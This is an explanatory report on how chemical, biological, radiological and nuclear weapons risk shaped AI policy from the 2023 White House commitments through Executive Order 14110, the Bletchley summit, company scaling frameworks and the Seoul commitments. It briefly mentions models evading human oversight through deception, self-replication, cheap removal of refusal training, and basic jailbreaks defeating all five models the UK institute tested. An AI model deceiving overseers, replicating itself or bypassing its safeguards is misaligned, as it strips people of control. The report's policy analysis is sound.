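Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Musk's xAI has never publicly joined, and it is unclear whether the White House invited it, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

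When the first seven companies signed, OpenAI had already published its tests of GPT-4 for weapons risks, and Anthropic published its own weapons tests five days later. The evidence for the other signatories comes from a later review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covered what each company had made public by the end of 2024. The table shows its findings on weapons testing.

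| Company | Signed | Weapons testing of its own models, as published by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes, for Gemini |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes, for Nova |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes, for Llama 3.3 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Reported that its CBRN testing was expanding |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | No results for Phi-4, its flagship |
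| Scale AI | September 2023 | None found, though it helped to create a test of models' weapons knowledge |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Stability AI | September 2023 | None found |
| Apple | July 2024 | None found |

Most of the first seven signatories had published something about weapons, but none of the later ones had done so for its own models. The first group built most of the leading general-purpose models, which explains the split. Microsoft is less of an exception than it looks, because it also sold access to OpenAI's models, and the July text arguably did not require it to test Phi-4, which did not lead the industry.

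The table cannot show that the commitments caused Google, Amazon or Meta to start testing, because the same 17 months also included an executive order, two international summits and the example set by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They relied on the companies' own publications and used each company's flagship model for indicators about a particular model.

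The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

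Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, but that figure includes full marks given by default to companies whose models did not produce audio or images. The eight companies whose models did averaged 84%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the study gives averages of both 17% and 23%. The 23% falls to 17% if Palantir loses the full marks it received by default for not developing frontier models. Most companies had published nothing on protecting weights that earned a point. The second-lowest area was rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, at 34%.

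The red-teaming commitment, which covers weapons, scored almost as low, at 35%. Seven companies earned the mark for internal testing and eight earned the mark for external testing, four of those eight by taking part in the same event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published tests covering all five risks. Google, Amazon and Meta had reported on weapons but lost the mark because of gaps in their reporting on other risks, such as tool use or self-replication.

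These scores measure what the companies disclosed more than what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports on new models, but no other evidence that they were keeping their commitments, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their weights. The study also doesn't compare their practices with those before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include regular public reports, partly to show whether the commitments had changed what companies do.

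Other reviews were also mixed. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He said that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks because the program included them. OpenAI may have changed the program in between, or the reviewers may have read its rules differently. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders didn't know the results of companies' red teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

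After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia said that they would or that their position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others gave general statements about working with the new administration.

### What the commitments added

OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for weapons risks before they made the commitments. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments", which was probably true for those two companies.

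The commitments mattered more for the rest of the industry. The White House turned the separate choices of a few developers into a common list of risks, which included weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. It also got a public promise to test for weapons risk from companies that had apparently never made one, including some that did not develop frontier models. With an agreed text to work from, Warner could then press the companies to extend their promises, and researchers could score them.

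The commitments' effect on testing is harder to establish, because most later signatories published nothing about weapons and those that did had other reasons to test. The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and by July it was already drafting the executive order.

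## What did the October 2023 executive order require?

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers visas for AI researchers, patents, competition, healthcare, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI, as well as weapons. The main provisions on weapons are in Section 4, which RAND staff had helped to draft. Most of them instruct a federal agency to write a report, a standard or a test, but Section 4.2 instructs the Commerce Department to demand information from AI developers.

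### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) defines the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has learned from broad data, generally without people labeling the data, and it works in many contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition gives three examples of these tasks:

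- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The last example is a form of loss of control, so the order included that danger alongside weapons and hacking. Section 4 has a subsection on CBRN threats and another on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but none on models that evade control.

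A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of staff comments on the order from the think tank CNAS, researcher Paul Scharre explained that this is because others can often undo a model's refusal training for a few hundred dollars. Scharre also called all three risks "somewhat speculative", although existing models showed early signs of such abilities.

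The definition is hard to apply before a model is trained, because nobody can be sure that the model makes weapons easier to build until someone has tested it. The order therefore used the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in for danger.

### The two computing thresholds

Biden told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty to report applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, which is 1,000 times lower.

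Developers can estimate the computing that a training run needs with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of data, such as a short word or, in some biological models, one letter of DNA. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

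Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the general threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, and the company would not have to report the model.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is a biological example. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the biological threshold but only about a forty-fifth of the general one, so the order would not have covered such a model without the lower threshold. However, Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump had revoked the order.

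Most biological design tools are much smaller than Evo 2. RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, has 130 million parameters and took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). That estimate, based on eight chips running for four weeks, is about 1/270 of the biological threshold. The same training would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The paper concludes that controls on computing may work for the largest language models but would probably miss most biological tools.

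The lower threshold formally gave biological models more oversight than general ones, as CSET had noted, but it affected very few models. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model was above it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a study of how much computing biological models use, also found potential gaps in the order's coverage.

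Tim Fist of CNAS defended the lower threshold because he thought specialized biological models gave people a fairly clear way to do a lot of harm in the near term. His example was a 2022 paper about running a drug-discovery system "in reverse", which matches the experiment by Urbina and colleagues. But that system designed chemicals, so a threshold for models of biological sequences would not have covered it.

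Officials set the general threshold to cover future models, not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre wrote that the computing used to train the largest models was doubling about every 10 months, and at that rate a model would cross the threshold roughly two years after GPT-4. In September 2024, the Commerce Department still thought that all or nearly all models in use were below it.

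The thresholds also changed the order's scope. A model trained only on DNA has not learned from broad data, so it arguably falls outside the definition in Section 3(k), yet the lower threshold covers such models. The size of the training run had in effect replaced the model's ability to help with weapons as the test for reporting.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, under the Defense Production Act, from companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red teaming, based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had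 not yet written.

The order required anyone who owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Fist calculated that the reporting cutoff corresponded to about 50,000 of the best chips then available, enough to train a model using 10^26 operations in about 40 days.

Until NIST wrote its guidance, companies were to report the results of any red teaming they had done on four subjects:

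- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire and use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread

This list closely follows the five risks in the July commitments. However, it includes biological weapons but not chemical or radiological ones, and it leaves out societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The order addressed discrimination by directing agencies to enforce existing civil rights and consumer protection laws, but the government did not ask developers for their test results on it.

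The choice of statute may have helped determine which risks developers had to report. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information for national defense, which the act defines to include military production, critical infrastructure and homeland security. Evidence that a model could help a terrorist fits that purpose easily, while evidence that it gives biased answers about job applicants doesn't.

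Companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had conducted, but the interim list did not require them to conduct any, so a developer that had never tested its model for weapons risk had no results to report. Developers also did not need the government's approval before releasing a model, and Scharre noted that the order did not specify what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

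### Government tests and the CBRN section

Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, 270 days to develop a plan for tools and facilities to test AI models. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, it was to build tools to assess whether a model's output might pose a nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threat. The tools had to work on models somewhat more capable than existing ones, and the department was also to develop safeguards against the same threats. The order also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

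Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and began by ordering two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons and how AI could help counter them. It had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, then tell the president which types of model were risky and how to regulate or oversee them. The Department of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. That study had to cover AI's potential benefits and dangers, and the risks of training models on government data about pathogens.

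The rest of Section 4.4 concerns the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA, so nothing after the Homeland Security study is specific to chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Two later provisions addressed other routes to the same danger. Section 4.7 required agencies to check whether releasing federal data could help someone develop CBRN weapons, including by using the data to train AI. This matters most in biology, because the government owns or funds some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures, as CSET pointed out. Section 4.6 covered openly released model weights, on which the July commitments had set no rules, but it required only a public consultation and a report with recommendations.

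### How DNA screening became a condition of federal funding

Most commercial DNA sellers already screened orders voluntarily as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Biosecurity experts, including a federal advisory board, had recommended mandatory screening for nearly two decades.

The order tied screening to federal research funding. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a screening framework. Every agency that funds life-science research then had another 180 days to require its grantees to buy only from sellers that follow the framework. The health department's earlier guidance was voluntary, so CSET's 2024 review of the order's progress described the new rule as "a federal screening requirement for the first time".

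The requirement applies to sellers only indirectly, since a company that does not want federally funded customers can still ignore it. Chatbots also had little to do with its origins. The order justified the requirement on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse, but the specialists on CSET's panel traced it to years of earlier work, including a 2015 report on the health department's guidance and a screening research program run by the intelligence agencies' research arm. Concern about AI gave biosecurity specialists a chance to get a rule that many of them had long wanted.

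OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* divides the obligations into six actions. A seller has to declare that it follows the framework, screen orders for sequences of concern, check customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect its data. Sellers were to compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and the length was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. The revised framework asks sellers to confirm every customer's identity and verify that anyone who orders a sequence of concern has a legitimate use for it.

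The framework also covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. CSET had asked in 2023 whether it would. These manufacturers must build screening into the machines and track who uses them.

Enforcement relied on sellers to certify that they followed the framework, renew the certificate each year and promise to tell customers if they stopped. As a check, the order told Homeland Security to design stress tests of the screening systems and report the results every year. CSET's panelists expected other difficulties, because whether a sequence is dangerous depends on how someone uses it, and sellers had very little guidance on which customers count as legitimate.

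The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) shows how the condition worked in practice. In November 2024, the department told its grants officers to write the condition into new life-science awards, and grantees had to pass it on to any organization they funded in turn. It applied to orders of 200 nucleotides or more after 30 days, which was sooner than OSTP's government-wide deadline of April 2025.

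### What agencies had delivered by January 2025

Agencies met most of the early deadlines for the weapons provisions, but the parts that would have lasted longest were unfinished when Trump revoked the order.

| Task | Deadline in the order | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers | January 2024 | One survey sent in January 2024, with a permanent rule proposed that September but not final |
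| Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats | April 2024 | Finished in April 2024 and public in June |
| National Academies study | Contract by February 2024, with no date for the study itself | Under way, and published in March 2025 |
| DNA screening framework | April 2024 | Published in April 2024 and revised in September |
| Screening as a condition of grants | October 2024 | In new Energy Department awards, with a government-wide grace period until April 2025 |

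Biden had asked Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating or overseeing risky models. The department's report ran to 24 pages, according to MeriTalk. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas presented it as longer-term objectives that could guide later policy. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the recommendations as extending what companies had already promised.

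The National Academies published their study two months after the order ended. The committee found that existing AI biological tools could design toxins, although the threat would probably be local. The tools had limited ability to modify viruses and bacteria. None could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Producing any such design in a laboratory also remained a significant barrier, according to the institutions' summary, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025).

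The study could not test the warning about the dangers of chatbots that Casagrande and Amodei had brought to Washington in 2023. Section 4.4 had asked about AI in general, but the committee's assignment focused on tools trained on biological data, and the committee treated general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude as out of scope. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also explains that the committee saw no classified information and did not intend the report as a threat assessment.

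The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require developers to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total.

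BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) says the reports would cover tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. Most of the bureau's legal argument was about whether the US military could rely on American models. Its explanation of the rule starts with the supply, reliability and security of models for defense contractors, and mentions hostile groups building weapons only at the end. The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences for a separate survey, although the order set its strictest threshold for them. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

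NIST worked with an industry research group on technical standards for DNA screening. Mackelprang, Rivera and colleagues published NIST's draft guide for sellers in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (February 2025). The framework stayed in place for a few months after the order ended, until a new order from Trump in May 2025 led agencies to start revising or replacing it, according to the health department's ASPR page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

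### What changed for AI companies

Under the order, AI developers had to do little new testing. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the Homeland Security report noted that developers already had internal evaluations and red teaming, though their approaches varied. By October 2023, fifteen companies had also promised some form of weapons testing. Almost every model in use was below the threshold, so the order probably did not require Google, Amazon or Meta to run the weapons tests they published by the end of 2024.

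The order newly required developers to report to the government. The July commitments let companies choose what to share, but the January 2024 survey was mandatory. It could cover information that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect model weights. Developers also had to disclose training runs they were still planning, which none of the commitments covered.

It is difficult to tell whether this reporting changed how anyone built or released a model. The Defense Production Act generally keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders do not know which companies replied to the survey or what they reported about biological weapons. A company may test more carefully if it knows officials will read the results, but it could also skip tests to avoid reporting the results.

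The order added help with CBRN weapons to the US government's definition of a dangerous model, and it made biological weapons the first subject on which developers had to report test results to the government. This suggests that the government reinforced the priority more than it originated it, since companies had brought most of the evidence to Washington. But the priority's legal basis was weak, because the order could be revoked and Commerce had only proposed its reporting rule.

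The government's plans for testing still depended on companies' consent. In October 2024, Biden issued the national security memorandum on AI that Section 4.8 of the order had called for. According to the National Academies, the memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether the models could speed up the development of biological weapons.

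## What did the Bletchley Park summit change?

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order, the UK opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. About 150 people attended the two-day event, including ministers, company executives and academics. The summit put no legal duties on companies, but it influenced them through the risks the UK chose to discuss, a request the UK sent them beforehand and the testing body it launched there.

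### How the UK chose the risks

The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the summit's agenda to the risks of misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that it did not mean to minimize misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international talks and national policies could handle them better.

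Civil rights and labor groups objected to this narrow scope. The UK argued that other forums, such as the OECD and the G7 group of rich democracies, already dealt with the remaining harms. But nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, belonged to neither of those bodies nor to the Global Partnership on AI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK was therefore leaving the other harms to meetings that most of these countries did not attend.

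The UK government's published research for the summit was broader and less certain than the agenda. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper, has sections on societal harms, misuse and loss of control. On weapons, it reports that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk, that existing systems still had a limited effect, and that novel laboratory work remained difficult. It was also unclear whether chatbots helped more than a web search, because no study had yet controlled for web search. Casagrande told US senators much the same a few weeks later.

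The UK gave biological attack a leading place on the agenda even though its own paper rated the current danger as limited. It justified this on the grounds that better models might soon remove some of the barriers to such an attack. The paper also treats discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, since the model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. If that is right, the summit's subjects were less distinct from the harms it left to others than the agenda implied.

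### What the attendees agreed

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' conclusions from the eight roundtables held on the first day. The misuse roundtable, chaired by Canada's industry minister, was more definite than the discussion paper. Its summary states that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, but cites no evidence for this. A week later, ministers told the UK Parliament that demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had informed the attendees, so some may have relied on those.

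The roundtable on loss of control found existing systems relatively easy to control and saw no existential risk from them. But it could not rule out such a risk from future systems, and raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. A fourth roundtable covered the harms the agenda had left to other forums. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported that frontier AI already posed an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

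Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Like the roundtables, it covers more than the agenda did. Before turning to frontier models, it lists fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues it calls "critically important". The signatories were "especially concerned" about misuse and loss of control in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation. The declaration does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the governments jointly endorsed a concern narrower than CBRN.

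Frank offers a diplomatic reason for the emphasis on biology. He wrote that every country at the summit had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which is nearly right, although Israel never has. Agreement on that subject was therefore easy. Cybersecurity was harder because Washington regarded China, which the UK had invited, as a major source of attacks, and the talks dealt mainly with criminals and other non-state groups. The declaration may therefore emphasize biology as much because rival governments could all condemn biological weapons as because they thought that harm most likely.

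The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and many wanted governments to tackle current harms just as urgently.

### The request to companies

The declaration's signatories asked developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but the UK had already made a more specific request in September 2023, when Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the page that collects the replies, lists nine areas the policies had to cover, including red teaming and the security of model weights. Anthropic had answered privately by 5 October, according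 to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

The replies came out on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection joined late. These were the same seven companies that had made the first White House commitments in July, counting Google DeepMind as Google, so the request extended the pressure on them but reached no new companies.

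On the same day, the government published its own list of good practice under the nine headings. Six came from the July commitments. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data and "responsible capability scaling", which was listed first. This was the UK's term for the approach that frontier safety frameworks take, including plans to pause. It linked test results to release decisions, which the July text had not done. The government described the list as a menu and did not require any of it.

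The list advises companies to test whether a model could help someone develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Like the July commitments, it omits nuclear weapons. It also recommends tests for hacking, deception, self-replication and discrimination. The government's example of how a company might set a risk threshold was a model that makes cyberattacks or fraud more likely. A company could have followed the guidance on thresholds without setting one for weapons.

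OpenAI's reply, reproduced in AGORA, gives some evidence that the July promises changed what a company tested. OpenAI had checked whether its image generator DALL-E 3 could produce diagrams or visual instructions useful for CBRN weapons, and described this as part of its voluntary commitments. The testers found minimal risk because the images were inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and an attacker would still have needed materials. OpenAI also reported that the Frontier Model Forum had started work on a confidential way for companies to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, with CBRN among the first subjects.

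### How far companies met the list

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15 specialists in AI safety, regulation and forecasting, compared the replies with the government's list, which they divided into 42 practices. They gave two points for a practice that a company clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score. The comparison did not include Inflection.

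| Company | Share of points | Capability scaling policy in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points on capability scaling. Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, both of which are difficult for a company that publishes its weights. None of the six met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being ready to withdraw a model quickly. This is a serious omission where weapons are concerned, because a company might discover only after release that its model gave real help to someone trying to make one.

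The scores are a rough guide. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of the method. They judged what companies had written and weighted all 42 practices equally, so a company lost as much for not letting outsiders examine its training data as for having no plan to pause. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought this practice might be too vague to be useful. They did not score weapons testing separately.

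*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the policy of Anthropic, the top scorer, with the government's guidance and urges the company to define risk thresholds that others could verify. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that developers would keep building stronger systems by default and that even the most careful gave only vague conditions for stopping.

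### Where the first safety frameworks came from

The idea that the UK called responsible capability scaling came from ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organization. ARC Evals described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023. ARC Evals thought a good policy should show how likely a developer is to notice that further scaling has become too dangerous, and to act on it.

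Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other work. The policy considered two sources of catastrophe, which were misuse, including help with CBRN weapons, and models that act and copy themselves without human control. The UK's agenda had nearly the same two risks and the same exclusions.

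Anthropic loosely modeled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2. A model at that level might give weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic left other companies' chatbots out of the comparison so that it could not use a rival's dangerous product to excuse its own.

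The policy's level 3 threshold for misuse was general, and Anthropic chose to test for biological weapons risks first, building on its work with outside biosecurity experts. Tests for the other CBRN weapons and for hacking would follow.

OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracks four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. For each, it has four levels, which for CBRN are:

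- Low: the model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine.
- Medium: it gives existing experts meaningfully better help to make a known threat.
- High: it lets an expert develop a new threat, or gives someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningful help to make a known one.
- Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone make a known one, or can do the whole job itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

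OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought its risk to Medium or below, and would keep developing it only if they brought its risk to High or below. OpenAI was especially worried about the High level for biology and chemistry because the materials are easier to get than those for nuclear or radiological weapons. This may help explain why it later narrowed the category to biology and chemistry.

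### Whether the summit caused, hastened or copied the frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before the summit, so the summit alone cannot have caused it. The preparations are a more plausible influence. The UK had announced its objectives on 4 September, including measures that individual companies should take, and its envoys were already talking to frontier developers. In its reply to the UK, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies, wrote that it wanted every frontier developer to have one, and added, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy".

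It is unclear whether "this" means the government's support or Anthropic's own wish that others would follow. The second reading better fits the order of the sentences, and it also fits Anthropic's announcement of the policy, which credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired Anthropic's own. The policy does refer to "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, so Anthropic was paying attention to what officials might want. The coming summit may have affected when Anthropic published, but there is little sign that it affected the content.

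There is a better case that the summit hastened OpenAI's work. *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the company's Preparedness team just before the summit, and the update that OpenAI prepared for the UK promised a framework, which publicly committed the company almost eight weeks before the framework was ready. Aleksander Madry, who led the team, told a US Senate forum on 6 December that it was still being developed. But OpenAI already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved releases of the most capable models and had reviewed GPT-4. The introduction to the finished framework refers to the White House commitments and to other organizations' scaling policies, but not to the summit.

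The evidence is strongest for the government copying companies. The UK wrote that its list combined practices that some developers already used with others that researchers were considering. Its phrase "responsible capability scaling" resembles "responsible scaling policy", the name that ARC Evals and Anthropic used. Dario Amodei then presented Anthropic's policy at Bletchley. According to Anthropic's *Policy recap Q4 2023*, the company hoped the policy would guide other developers and be a prototype for regulation.

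The UK adopted the idea of capability scaling policies, which gave it an authority that one company's policy lacked. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had to answer a question about capability scaling that the White House had never asked, and the review made it easy to see where they had no policy. At the roundtable that Donelan chaired, participants wanted such policies in place in "months, not years", and the Seoul commitments followed the next May.

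The UK had less influence on the weapons thresholds. Anthropic wrote its own before the government's guidance existed, and the government did not ask for a weapons threshold in that guidance. OpenAI had been testing for CBRN risks since its work on GPT-4. The summit helped spread a type of policy in which CBRN was already central.

### The UK AI Safety Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the UK launched it at the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent the summer recruiting specialists in computer science and security. The institute's first goal was to be ready to test the models companies would release in 2024.

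To do that, it needed access to models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on 2 November, ten countries and the EU met with leading developers and agreed to work together on testing. China was not among them. The developers included Mistral and Musk's xAI, neither of which had signed the White House commitments. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models, but the statement sets no deadlines, names no particular tests and doesn't specify what would happen if a model failed.

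The UK gave the institute a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Chemistry and biology were still likely early subjects, because biological attack was one of the agenda's main examples of misuse. Governments also have an advantage in this kind of testing. Academics can study bias in a public chatbot without a secure setting or officials with clearance, but the UK's list of practices noted that tests touching on national security might need both, which a state can provide more easily than a university.

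In May 2024, the institute published results for five unnamed language models. Several answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute also tested the models' hacking skills, their ability to carry out tasks on their own, and their safeguards. Basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards of all five. The chemistry and biology results gave governments evidence that did not come from a developer or its contractors, but the questions, like Casagrande's, measured knowledge rather than uplift.

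## How did the priority reach the Seoul commitments and EU rules?

Six months after Bletchley Park, the UK and South Korea held a second AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, its first day, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. The companies promised to manage "severe risks", and each could decide which risks those were. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control.

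### What the companies promised at Seoul

Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Musk's xAI. In February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also joined, as MLex (2025) reported. The Seoul commitments therefore included companies from Asia and the Gulf, where the White House commitments had no signatories.

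Each company promised to publish its framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples. Companies could base their thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, or how people would use the model. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or release the model. The White House text had no such rule, the gap Ee and O'Brien had pointed out in 2023. The Seoul promises are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

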